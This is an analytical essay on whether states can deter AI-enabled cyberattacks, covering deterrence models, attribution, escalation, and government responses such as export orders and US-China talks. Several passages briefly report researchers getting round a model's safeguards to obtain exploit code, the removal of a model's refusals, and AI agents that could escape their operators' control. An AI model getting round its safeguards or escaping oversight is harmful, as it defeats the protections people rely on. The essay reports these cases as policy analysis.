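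The two camps debated each other directly in *Is Deterrence Possible in Cyberspace?* (Harknett and Nye, 2017). Their disagreement is partly about terminology. Nye later wrote in The Strategist's *Deterrence in cyberspace* that persistent engagement reinforces deterrence, because disrupting attackers raises their costs. They disagree in substance about attacks below the level of war. Nye expects threats, ties and rules to prevent some of these attacks, while Harknett expects them to continue whatever the defender threatens, so that only action affects the outcome.

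Evidence has done little to settle this debate. Soesanto, in *Cyber Deterrence Revisited*, blames the theory's slow progress on a lack of operational data. Governments keep their operations secret, and nobody can count the attacks a rival considered and rejected. Continued Chinese intrusions into American agencies fit Harknett's view, but the absence of any destructive attack on the American power grid fits Lindsay's and Nye's.

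### A simple model

All of these writers make claims about what an attacker expects to gain and lose. A simple model puts the main quantities together. A state attacks if

pV − c − aL > 0

where

- p is the chance that the attack succeeds,
- V is the value of success to the attacker,
- c is the cost of the attack,
- a is the chance that the victim identifies and punishes the attacker,
- L is the attacker's loss if punished.

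Denial lowers the attacker's chance of success (p) or raises the cost of attacking (c). Punishment depends on the chance that the attack is attributed (a) and the loss the attacker would then suffer (L). Norms also work mainly through a and L, since a state's reputation suffers only if others know what it did. Entanglement would need a separate term, because the attack harms the attacker's own interests even if nobody finds out who did it.

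The following figures are illustrative, in arbitrary units. Let p = 0.05, V = 1,000, c = 40, a = 0.06 and L = 500. The attacker expects to gain 50, pay 40 and lose 30 to punishment, which gives −20, so it does not attack. If AI cuts the cost from 40 to 4, the result becomes +16 and the attack is worthwhile, although nothing else has changed. The defender can restore deterrence in several ways:

| Case | Expected gain − cost − expected punishment | Result |
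|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 50 − 40 − 30 | −20, no attack |
| AI cuts the cost to 4 | 50 − 4 − 30 | +16, attack |
| As above, and better defence cuts p to 0.03 | 30 − 4 − 30 | −4, no attack |
| As above, but with p at 0.05 and a raised to 0.10 | 50 − 4 − 50 | −4, no attack |
| As above, but with a at 0.06 and L raised to 800 | 50 − 4 − 48 | −2, no attack |

The attacker is deterred again if p falls below 0.034, a rises above 0.092 or L rises above about 767. Cutting the success rate by a third, or raising the chance of punishment by about half, is therefore enough to offset a tenfold fall in the cost of attacking. This works because cost was only part of what deterred the attacker, and even a free attack would bring the attacker only 40 more than before.

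The model leaves a lot out. It treats a state as a single decision-maker, while Nye stresses that Iran's Revolutionary Guards and its foreign ministry may see the same risk quite differently. A contractor that sells an intelligence service access to target systems may bear little of the punishment its government receives. Deterrence also depends on what the attacker believes about these quantities, and those beliefs can be wrong. AI is also unlikely to change only one of the quantities.

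### Cost and the number of targets

AI's effect on c, the attacker's cost, is the best established. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run through Britain's hardest simulated network cost $168, and GLM-5.3 turned published Firefox fixes into exploits for about $1,000 each. But a state must also pay for servers, people to choose targets, and new tools when victims discover the old ones, so its total cost may not fall tenfold.

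When attacks cost less, less valuable targets become worth attacking. With the figures above, a target had to be worth more than 1,400 to justify an attack before AI, but only more than 680 afterwards. Attacks on the new victims, such as state governments and small agencies, are the least likely to be investigated thoroughly, so AI adds attacks mainly in the grey zone where Lindsay expects deterrence to fail.

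Attackers can also hit many targets at once. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, a 2026 report from the Washington think tank CSIS, predicts that AI will make effective attacks more frequent, because less skilled hackers will get technical help and sophisticated ones will send swarms of AI agents against targets around the world.

A penalty that doesn't grow with the number of victims makes large campaigns more attractive than small ones. Suppose a state attacks ten targets and expects a net gain of 460 before any punishment. If each victim has an independent 6 per cent chance of exposing the state, and the state loses 500 each time, its expected punishment is 300 and the campaign is worth 160. But governments usually respond to a campaign as a whole. The chance that at least one victim exposes the state is 46 per cent, so if it loses 500 only once, its expected punishment is 231 and the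 campaign is worth 229.

A large campaign is riskier for the attacker than the separate risks of each intrusion suggest, because the discovery of one can expose the rest. Investigators who find a server that the attacker used for several intrusions can look for signs of it in hundreds of other networks. When the United States seized a few internet domains, QScan and QTRouter stopped working everywhere at once.

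AI can also reduce what a defender gains from this kind of disruption, which persistence relies on. An opponent forced to rebuild its tools loses little if AI agents do the rebuilding, as they did with one Russian-speaking operator's malware. Nye mentions that a victim can punish an attacker without identifying it, by publishing the attacker's code so that everyone can fix the flaw. This hurts an attacker who spent a year finding a zero-day, but much less if a model can find another in a week.

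### Whether defenders can fix the flaws first

Deterrence by denial depends on how likely an attack is to succeed. In *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, Lohn (2025), a researcher at Georgetown University, collected nine arguments that cyberspace favours attackers and nine that it favours defenders. Attackers choose the time and place and need to succeed only once, while defenders design the network, can watch everything in it, and can put several barriers between the entry point and the data. Lohn concluded that AI will strengthen some of these advantages and weaken others, and that no single answer covers the whole field. Much depends on who can use the AI. If its owners can control access, it favours whoever they let in, whereas a model that has spread freely is available to attackers and defenders alike.

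Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe asked in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019) what happens when both sides invest more. They found that additional investment helps the attacker at first and the defender later, once both are investing heavily. This simplified illustration, with invented numbers, shows why. A program has 20 flaws. The attacker and the defender each find any given flaw with the same chance f, and the defender fixes every flaw it finds. The attacker gets in if it finds at least one flaw that the defender missed, which has a probability of

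1 − (1 − f(1 − f))²⁰

| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Chance that the attacker has a usable flaw |
|---|---|
| 1% | 18% |
| 10% | 85% |
| 50% | 99.7% |
| 90% | 85% |
| 99% | 18% |

When both sides search little for flaws, the attacker finds almost nothing. As both search more, the attacker finds flaws that the defender has missed. Eventually the defender finds nearly everything, so nearly all the flaws the attacker finds have already been fixed. AI raises f, the share of flaws each side finds, and whether that helps or hurts the defender depends on how much both sides were already finding.

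Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD and thousands of other flaws elsewhere, which suggests that people had found only a small share of the flaws in important software. If so, the world is near the top of the table, where more searching helps attackers. Better models could then help defenders get through the dangerous middle of the table, but nobody knows how many flaws remain.

Defenders have to be better than attackers at finding flaws. American companies and agencies have a head start because they get the best models first, and Chinese models trail American ones in hacking by four to seven months. But a moderately better model helps less than one might expect, because the defender has to find almost everything. If the defender finds 90 per cent of the flaws and the attacker finds 50 per cent, the attacker still has a 64 per cent chance of having a usable one. That chance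 falls to about 10 per cent if the defender finds 99 per cent.

The illustration also assumes that the two sides find flaws independently. If they use similar models, they will tend to find the same flaws, which helps whichever side acts first. A defender that acts first removes the flaws a rival is most likely to find later.

To act first, defenders have to install a fix as well as write it, because attackers can turn a published fix into an exploit, as in the Firefox experiment. CSIS warns of severe vulnerability until defenders have fully adopted AI tools, and says the best results for automated repair so far come from controlled or pilot settings. It urges every organisation that uses business software to strengthen its defences within months. The report estimated that China either already had comparable models or would have them in slightly less than a year, and GLM-5.3 was released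 early in that range.

AI can also add flaws to software. Companies use it to write more and more code, and CSIS cites experts who think AI-generated code introduces new vulnerabilities more than 10 per cent of the time. This works against the eventual advantage Garfinkel and Dafoe predict for defenders, at least until models check code as well as they write it.

Patching has a limited effect on p, because the agents seen in 2026 mostly got in through stolen credentials and familiar mistakes. Nye adds a form of denial that works even when attackers get in. A power company with spare transformers and practised staff recovers quickly from sabotage, which lowers V for an attacker. Recovery does little against espionage, because a secret can't be taken back once a rival has read it.

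### Attribution when many groups share one tool

Deterrence depends partly on attribution, which Nye treats as a matter of degree with several audiences. The victim's government needs to be confident enough to act, and can use spies and intercepted messages as well as traces in its networks. The attacker knows what it did but not how much the victim knows. The public has to accept the accusation, and often can't see the best evidence. When the United States blamed North Korea for the 2014 attack on Sony Pictures, many technical experts doubted it until a leak suggested that the NSA had been inside North Korean networks, which also exposed the source of the evidence.

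Early guesses about who carried out an attack can be wrong. Many people blamed Russia when hackers stole 76 million addresses from JPMorgan Chase, but the Justice Department later charged a criminal gang. Attackers also deliberately imitate each other. *Deterrence in Cyberspace* (2019) describes a Russian attack on the 2018 Winter Olympics that went through North Korean IP addresses.

Lee, whose argument starts from Chinese attacks on Taiwan, thinks AI makes it harder to identify attackers because hackers are moving to Chinese models, whose developers do not report misuse as American ones do. Investigators do lose a source of evidence this way, but OpenAI published its first threat report only in 2024, and governments had identified state hackers for years before that.

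For identifying an attacker, where the model runs matters more than which country developed it. The developer has no record of how a downloaded model is used, but DeepSeek could keep records of requests to its own online service and share them with Chinese intelligence. Beijing might then know who was behind an attack, including one by another country's hackers, when Washington did not.

*Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) presents a mathematical model in which several attackers may strike one defender, which gets an unreliable signal of who did it. The defender wants to punish only the guilty party and is worse off if it punishes the wrong one. If one attacker becomes more aggressive, the defender suspects it more and the others less, so the others become more aggressive too. Deterrence against one state therefore depends on what all the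 others are doing.

In a simple example, again with invented numbers, two states' hackers use a tool like ARTEX with the same model and leave identical traces. If they attack ministries equally often, a victim who has only the traces should consider them equally likely to be responsible. If one becomes nine times as active as the other, it is responsible for nine in ten new intrusions, and the quieter state can attack with little risk of blame. The state groups and criminals that use ARTEX therefore make each other's attacks harder to attribute.

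*Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) considers a future in which confident attribution becomes impossible, but events so far do not support that. American officials judged that Chinese hackers were probably behind the breach of the intelligence agencies' research system, even though the attackers had used a tool that anyone could copy. The officials relied mainly on other clues. When attackers share tools, technical traces lose the most value as evidence of who was responsible, and those traces are also the evidence that a government can most easily publish. So AI may weaken the case a government can make in public more than its own confidence about who attacked it.

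Some of AI's effects help the defender. AI agents generate a lot of detectable activity, and models can search records for intruders faster than people can. According to Baliga and colleagues, detecting more attacks strengthens deterrence even if the defender gets no better at identifying the attackers.

Governments may hesitate to punish a cyberattack even when they know who carried it out. *Extending the ‘Attribution Problem’* examines Russia's interference in the 2016 American election and the destructive WannaCry and NotPetya outbreaks of 2017. In all three cases, the indirect effects made it hard to establish what the attackers intended and how far they were to blame, and the paper concludes that this discourages governments from punishing. AI agents add another version of this problem. If an agent damages a hospital's computers while looking for something else, investigators would have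 to establish whether its operators ordered the damage, allowed it or knew nothing about it.

### Punishing what every power does

The term a is the chance that the victim identifies the attacker multiplied by the chance that it then punishes the attacker. The value of 0.06 could mean that the victim identifies the attacker 30 per cent of the time and punishes it in 20 per cent of those cases. Raising the first figure to 46 per cent would just reach the threshold of 0.092. But if the victim never punishes attackers, even identifying them every time would not deter them.

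Governments are reluctant to punish espionage because they all practise it. The United States would find it awkward to impose severe sanctions for a break-in at the CIA while the NSA breaks into Chinese ministries. Libicki likewise argues, in a later article on American deterrence, that the United States clearly has the means to punish other states and that the hard part is persuading them that it will.

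*The Lawful Losers*, a 2025 article, argues that democracies find deterrence in cyberspace especially hard because they face legal oversight and must justify their actions openly. They often rely on defence or limited sanctions, which adversaries regard as negligible. Authoritarian states face fewer such limits. The argument is stronger for public punishment than for covert retaliation, which democracies can also carry out.

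AI could make punishment more credible by making cyber retaliation easier to repeat. Welburn and colleagues' objection holds when a state has only a few zero-days and would lose one by revealing it. A state that could easily find new ones could reveal some as a warning. But this would work only while attackers find flaws faster than defenders fix them, so the state would gain a better threat when its own networks were most exposed.

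AI might also change what governments are willing to tolerate. Reading one official's mail is ordinary espionage, but using AI agents to copy every citizen's records from hundreds of agencies may cause enough harm to justify a response. Governments have not agreed on the scale at which spying starts to justify one. The 2015 agreement suggests that they can single out a kind of spying they want to punish, but it did so by purpose, and a limit based on purpose is easier to state than one based on scale.

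*AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda that covers the protection of American AI developers, calls for clear commitments that still leave room to respond proportionately when attribution is contested. These aims are in tension because a threat to answer every breach of a frontier laboratory loses credibility the first time officials aren't sure who did it, while a promise to respond "as appropriate" gives an attacker little idea of what to expect.

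Two think tanks want governments to combine more kinds of pressure. The Stimson Center's *Beyond Denial* favours a strategy that goes beyond defence. RUSI's *Rethinking Cyber Deterrence in a Multipolar World* examines how Britain could prevent a repeat of an attack that threatened lives, and recommends prevention and response across every area of policy, adjusted to each opponent and built up over time. These approaches are most promising against the gravest attacks, which governments are already willing to punish, and less so against the quiet theft of government files.

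### Mistaking an intrusion for preparation for war

A defender who finds an intruder often can't tell whether the intruder is spying or preparing for sabotage, and this uncertainty is more dangerous in a crisis. If Taiwan found agents in its power companies' networks during a military confrontation, it might reasonably conclude that an attack was imminent, even if the agents were only gathering information.

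Automation makes such a mistake more likely. AI agents can reach many systems in a few hours, and a sudden wave of intrusions looks more like the opening of a war than a single careful intrusion does. Agents may also enter systems that a cautious spy would avoid. The attackers of July 2026 moved from a Taiwanese government portal towards the nuclear safety agency, and a victim cannot tell whether a person chose that target or an agent found a connection to it. An operator who has given an agent only a general goal may not know either.

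*Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* warns that AI-enabled activity below the level of war could turn a minor crisis into a major war without the usual intermediate steps. It also warns that if a lead of several months in AI seems decisive, a state that is falling behind may be tempted to attack its rival's AI infrastructure, and nobody knows how the rival would respond.

The record of cyber conflict gives some reason for calm, but it is a weaker guide to fast operations by agents, because people ran most past operations and could stop them. Nye lists attacks on Estonia, Iran's nuclear programme, Saudi Aramco, Sony and Ukraine's electricity grid, and describes their effects on national security as relatively modest. One of Lohn's propositions is that cyber conflict has escalated within cyberspace but not yet out of it. Some scholars even think that hacking works as a pressure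 valve by letting states hurt each other without shooting.

The risk of escalation can itself deter an attacker, and Lohn counts it among the defender's advantages. Suppose the attacker in the model sees a one in a thousand chance that its intrusion will start a conflict in which it would lose 50,000. That adds an expected loss of 50, far more than the 16 it hoped to gain. The risk doesn't deter an attacker that never considers it, and a service that launches hundreds of cheap intrusions may consider each one less carefully.

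Defenders can also raise tensions. A state may enter a rival's networks to look for planned attacks on its own, and the rival may read this as preparation for an attack. Beckerman (2022) explains how this cyber security dilemma, in which each side's precautions alarm the other, could lead to conventional military clashes. Researchers at the Cato Institute, an American think tank that generally favours a restrained foreign policy, conclude that the United States should avoid pre-emptive cyber strikes on great powers and instead share intelligence and repair its own systems.

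Harknett thinks persistence is safer than deterrence. He told Fifth Domain that the focus on deterrence had been the most escalatory approach, because the United States sat back while other states grew bolder, and that persistence consists mostly of resilience and defence. AI strengthens the arguments both for and against persistence. Cheap attacks make waiting more dangerous, but if agents carried out a strategy of constant contact, both sides' automated tools would be in each other's networks all the time, with fewer people watching what they do.

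Governments can reduce the risk by talking to each other, as Washington did in 2016 when it used a hotline designed for cyber incidents to warn Moscow about election hacking. Such a channel helps only if someone can explain the operation. The US Army has asked for AI agents that hide and send back as little as possible, and an army using such agents might not know what to tell the other side.

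## What governments have done to deter or limit AI-enabled attacks

In 2026 governments tried to keep strong models away from attackers, repair their own networks faster, punish hackers and agree on rules with each other. Few of these measures have had a visible effect on attacks. British Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee on 30 November that November had brought more AI-assisted cyberattacks than the previous six months combined, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. Part of that rise may reflect better detection, because investigators learned only in the autumn what traces the ARTEX framework leaves.

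### A voluntary review before release

President Trump's executive order of 2 June set up the main American scheme for examining powerful models (White House, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). Developers who take part give the government a model up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, who get it before the public does. The head of the NSA uses classified tests to decide which models are good enough at hacking to qualify. Officials also help developers choose the partners who get early access. The order rules out any mandatory licence for releasing a model.

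An earlier draft from May would have given the government up to 90 days, and some people in the industry wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a note by the Washington lobbying firm BGR. The think tank CSIS supports the 30-day review but wants it to be as transparent as possible to companies and the public. Classified tests make that difficult, since a developer may not know in advance which score would bring its model under the scheme.

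The government soon began to influence model releases. After talks with officials, OpenAI at first gave GPT-5.6 only to vetted partners, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Those partners had some time to look for flaws in their own systems before others could use the model.

### The order of 12 June

Ten days after ruling out a mandatory licence, the administration imposed one on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two models Anthropic had released on 9 June. They share the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and only about 50 organisations could use it. On 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic in a letter that it needed permission to export either model or to let foreign nationals in any country use it, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality,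 so it switched both models off for everyone. A US official confirmed the letter, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

The letter cited national security but gave no details, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published when the order ended, explained that Amazon researchers had found a way around some of the model's safeguards. Fable 5 then identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the concern with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to a Fortune report cited by IBTimes UK.

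Anthropic gave the same work to other models. Several weaker ones found the same flaws, and every model tested could write the same demonstration, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. If that is right, the order did not keep this ability from China, which already had it. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, and the government does not appear to have published its own assessment.

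There was still a case for acting early, because Anthropic expects that someone will eventually find a method that unlocks a wide range of Fable's hacking abilities, and the government may have feared that Amazon's method was a first step. But a ban on foreign nationals is a poor defence against a foreign intelligence service, which can use American stand-ins or false accounts from the grey market, so the order affected customers who gave their real names much more than spies.

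The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again from 26 June and lifted the order on 30 June. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported method more than 99 per cent of the time, though it also blocked more harmless requests than before. Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks in its models, work with the government on future releases and report malicious activity, according to Hindustan Times' *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models, restoration begins tomorrow*. Anthropic also promised to let officials test its safeguards and to show them its threat reports before publication. The government therefore got firmer promises through the order than the voluntary scheme required, although Anthropic said it was already doing some of what it promised.

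Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had no objection to extensive safety tests but disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers".

No court ruled on whether the order was legal. Legion, an American legal software company, sued on 23 June because some of its developers were Canadians working from Canada. It told a federal court in Washington that the harm was "immediate, irreparable and existential", according to Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models*. *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted* (Sawicki, 2026) reports that Legion voluntarily withdrew the case after the government rescinded the order. Its chief executive, Arthur Rothrock, had asked what would stop the government from doing the same to OpenAI.

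### What allies learned from it

The order treated British, Australian and Canadian users the same as Chinese ones. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank, concluded that allied governments would have to treat their dependence on American AI as a strategic risk, since Washington could withdraw access overnight. ASPI's *US export control on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) adds that G7 leaders discussed a "trusted partners" framework to give allies access to advanced American models, particularly for cyber security. The leaders apparently did not adopt it.

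In Britain's House of Lords, Beeban Kidron asked whether dependence on American companies in health, education and security had become a critical vulnerability. The minister, Baroness Lloyd, did not address national security but stressed that Britain needed its own AI capabilities, according to Computer Weekly's *US suspension of Anthropic models prompts AI sovereignty calls*. Earlier in June, the European Commission had published a proposal to stop foreign states from controlling the EU's access to strategically important AI. Brussels would probably see the order as a vindication, according to Solicitors Journal's *What Anthropic’s model shutdown means for AI law and contracts* (2026).

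The order hurt defenders abroad more than attackers. When it ended, Anthropic was still negotiating access to Mythos 5 for its foreign partners in Project Glasswing, and security teams outside the United States had fallen back on an older model, Opus 4.8. Parts of the NSA also lost access to Mythos 5 that month after the White House imposed limits (DiMolfetta, 2026). Alex Stamos, who organised the security experts' letter against the order, told Axios that Chinese military hackers were probably laughing at Americans for cutting each other off, and warned that China might have very good models it had not shown to anyone (*China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate*).

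Solicitors Journal compares the order with American controls on exporting strong encryption in the 1990s, which failed because encryption software was soon free everywhere. Frontier models are easier to control because their developers run them as a service and can cut users off, and because the models usually need a data centre. These differences don't help much against a state that has its own data centres and can download a rival open-weight model.

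### China's draft export ban

In October 2026 China's Commerce Ministry proposed a ban on exporting AI tools that can attack government networks or critical national infrastructure, or threaten military targets, Ding and Anderson reported for Bloomberg in November. The draft could also restrict the use abroad of language models that officials consider "world-leading". How much the ban would cover depends on how the ministry defines such tools, because any model that is very good at programming can probably help with an attack.

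An export ban on Chinese models would leave them available inside China. Charles Li, chief analyst at the Taiwanese security firm TeamT5, thinks Beijing increasingly regards models' hacking abilities as "strategic assets". If he is right, the Ministry of State Security and its contractors would keep the best Chinese models while foreign criminals and other states lost access to new ones. This could reduce attacks overall without protecting Taiwan's or America's government networks from China.

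Chinese developers had begun to limit their models by mid-November. Tencent reduced the hacking functions of its Hy4 model before releasing it, and Moonshot did much the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Alibaba released the latest version of its flagship Qwen model without publishing its weights. The draft ban is only one possible reason. Z.ai had already delayed the release of GLM-5.3's weights in August for safety work, and Alibaba may earn more from a model that customers can't download. Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, cited safety, saying models would soon reach a point "where it's actually possible to do harm".

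Leaving attack material out of a model's training should work better than teaching the model to refuse, because refusals can be removed. Anthropic's researchers removed most of GLM-5.3's refusals, and the model kept most of its skill. Removing refusals would not give a model skills it had never learned. A state with enough computing power could still teach them, since Z.ai greatly improved its own model's hacking in two months of further training. Xiaojian Li, who founded the safety company Fangcun AI, called leaving the material out a good balance between cost and effectiveness but "not perfect". No independent tester appears to have measured how much weaker the new models are at attack.

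The restrictions also can't recall models that have already been released. Anyone can still run GLM-5.3, and the DeepSeek models that ran most of the documented ARTEX attacks are still in circulation. If Chinese companies keep their strongest models private, tests of public models will become a less reliable guide to what the Chinese state has. A longer lag in those tests might then mean only that China has become more secretive.

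### Faster repairs and better tools for defenders

The June executive order also told agencies to improve their own defences. CISA had 30 days to issue binding directives and other guidance for civilian agencies, and the Pentagon and the committee responsible for national security systems had the same deadline to act on the systems they oversee. The order created a clearinghouse, led by the Treasury, to coordinate the search for flaws, confirm which are real and decide which need fixing first. It also told CISA to help state and local authorities and operators such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get defensive tools, including frontier models where appropriate.

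Faster patching would help against the attacks seen so far. ARTEX typically makes many attempts to exploit known flaws that its targets haven't fixed, according to Hindustan Times, which draws on The New York Times. A 2021 CISA directive already required agencies to fix newer flaws that attackers were known to be using, normally within two weeks. Two weeks is slow against a tool that has gone from first targeting to privileged access in under three hours. Patching also doesn't stop attackers from using stolen passwords or access keys.

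CISA reported "numerous incidents" at federal, state and local bodies five months after the June order. Outsiders don't know which flaws the attackers used, so they can't tell whether agencies had missed deadlines or had met them and were breached another way.

The best evidence that early access helps defenders comes from Project Glasswing, which Anthropic started before the order. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in a single version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos, according to IBTimes UK. This is stronger evidence than the thousands of flaws that Glasswing members reported finding, because an attacker can still use a flaw that nobody has fixed. The count is still only an indirect measure, since most of the 271 flaws might never have interested a spy.

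On 2 June the administration wanted more defenders to have frontier models, but on 12 June it worked against that policy by taking away the strongest ones. An open-source security researcher told Axios that limits on American models could leave defenders with fewer ways to anticipate what Chinese models will soon be able to do.

CISA's shrinking staff is a more lasting problem. The agency had lost more than a third of its workforce by the spring, and the order then gave it new directives to write, new services to run and a part in the clearinghouse. The order expanded a federal hiring programme for security specialists, but new hires take time to become useful. CSIS would also have CISA design a national system for tracking breaches, although a new research centre would do the routine part. CSIS wants Congress to require or strongly encourage checks of government and civilian networks, and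 to pay for repairs by open-source projects, small companies and local utilities.

The US government's model testers are short of money too. The American counterpart of Britain's AI Security Institute gets about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of the British institute's budget, according to the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026).

### Indictments, seizures and sanctions

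American administrations of both parties have indicted and sanctioned Chinese hackers for years, and the FBI has occasionally had one arrested. In July 2025 Italian police detained a Chinese man whom American prosecutors accuse of helping to steal coronavirus vaccine research for Chinese intelligence. *Chinese hackers breach US software and law firms amid trade fight* (Lyngaas, 2025) reports that the FBI called him one of the first hackers linked to Chinese intelligence that it had captured. The FBI also estimates that China's hackers outnumber all FBI agents by at least 50 to 1. In September 2025 the security company Mandiant described suspected Chinese hackers who had stayed inside some American companies' networks for over a year. Indictments may have discouraged other hackers, but they had not stopped the spying.

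Seizures work faster, though the effect may not last. In September 2024 the FBI broke up a network of more than 200,000 infected devices used by the Flax Typhoon group, according to The Independent's *Investigation into Chinese hacking reveals 'broad and significant' spying effort, FBI says*. Two years later the FBI had to seize hacking tools from the company linked to that group. QScan and QTRouter stopped working once the Justice Department seized their domains. ARTEX is harder to shut down because it has no central server, and copies stayed in circulation after its developer withdrew the code.

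The June order directed the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. The threat of prosecution is more credible for criminals in countries that extradite suspects than for foreign intelligence officers.

The clearest US threat to China over AI in 2026 was about copying models. On 22 July Bessent warned that sanctions and export restrictions would be "on the table" for Chinese firms that secretly distilled American models on an industrial scale (Güldoğan, 2026, *US says Chinese companies could face sanctions for AI intellectual property theft*). He did not threaten developers whose models hackers use against government networks. As it had before the 2015 agreement with China on trade secrets, Washington threatened to punish commercial theft but not ordinary espionage. Threats over commercial theft are more credible because the United States doesn't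 claim a right to steal companies' secrets for its own firms.

Trump told Fox News, "We spy on China, they spy on us," adding that he thought Americans did it better. He gave the interview in November, according to Freedom Bunker's *China-Linked Hackers Suspected In Cyber Mayhem Of CIA, FBI Systems* (2026). Several outlets presented the remark as his answer to a later report, published on 4 December, that China-linked hackers were probably behind the breaches at the CIA, the FBI and the Department of Agriculture. He may have been responding to the breaches themselves, which were already public.

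Trump's remark probably made punishment for spying look less likely, including any sanctions Chinese leaders had feared over the CIA breach, because he described such breaches as normal. The remark may also have a benefit, since a government that accepts routine spying can more believably threaten to punish sabotage. However, Trump did not distinguish between the two, and an intruder inside a power company could take another of his comments, "It's life", as permission.

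The White House and the FBI did not immediately answer questions about the 4 December report, and CISA declined to comment, according to Gulf News. The Chinese embassy called the accusation "politically motivated disinformation". Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee, called the breaches "a call to action" and asked the administration to rebuild CISA. The US government does not appear to have announced any penalty by 5 December, but one day is too short to draw conclusions from that.

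### Talks and proposed rules

The agreements and proposals that could apply to AI-enabled attacks contain little about governments hacking each other's systems.

| Agreement or proposal | Main content | On attacks against government systems | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US–China AI talks | A line for reporting AI incidents, and shared protocols | Covers hackers outside government; no known limit on either state | Agreed in September, with no published rules for using the line |
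| Manchester Compact | Human control of AI, openness about risks, independent checks, public benefit | Only a general aim of keeping AI from "bad actors" | British proposal for the G20 summit of November 2027 |
| UN norms | Eleven voluntary rules for states' conduct online | Against intentional damage to critical infrastructure; no ban on spying | In place since 2015; not specific to AI |

The American and Chinese plan came out of 12 hours of talks in New York on 20 September between Bessent and China's Vice Premier He Lifeng, according to Qazinform's *US, China agree to establish AI security framework ahead of Washington summit*. *US, China to meet again on AI safety in two months* reports that Bessent wanted both sides to agree on the leading dangers, and that he listed uncontrollable agents and "cyber non-state actors" among the candidates. These subjects made agreement easier because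 neither government has to admit to hacking. Days later the two countries also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

An incident line could help if an American or Chinese AI agent escaped its operators' control and damaged the other country's systems. The agent's government could warn the other before it mistook the damage for an attack. The line would be much less useful if the agent were spying, because a warning would reveal the operation. The two sides also haven't said publicly what counts as an incident, who would staff the line or what should happen after an alert, as EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out on 17 November. They had planned to meet again in Shenzhen that month, but neither appears to have announced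 by early December that the meeting took place.

Burnham proposed the Manchester Compact days after a cyberattack forced Britain's Department for Work and Pensions to take some services offline. He told the parliamentary committee that AI had helped the attackers, though investigators had not yet identified them. The compact addresses a different worry, that AI may soon be able to improve itself without human direction, and is mainly about whether people can control AI systems and whether developers are honest about the risks. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists four principles, and none of them would commit a state not to attack another's networks. Trump is an obstacle even to these principles, because he wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president.

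The UN norms come closest to a rule on attacks. A UN group of experts from 20 governments, including the United States, China and Russia, set them out in a 2015 report, and the General Assembly called on all states to follow them. Under the norms, a state should not intentionally damage another's critical infrastructure or stop it from serving the public, and should not knowingly let others use its territory for unlawful cyberattacks. An attack that stopped benefit payments could break the first norm if a state was behind it, but copying files from the CIA's research system would not. Because that norm covers only intentional damage, a state could also deny breaking it by saying that nobody had ordered its AI agent to do harm.
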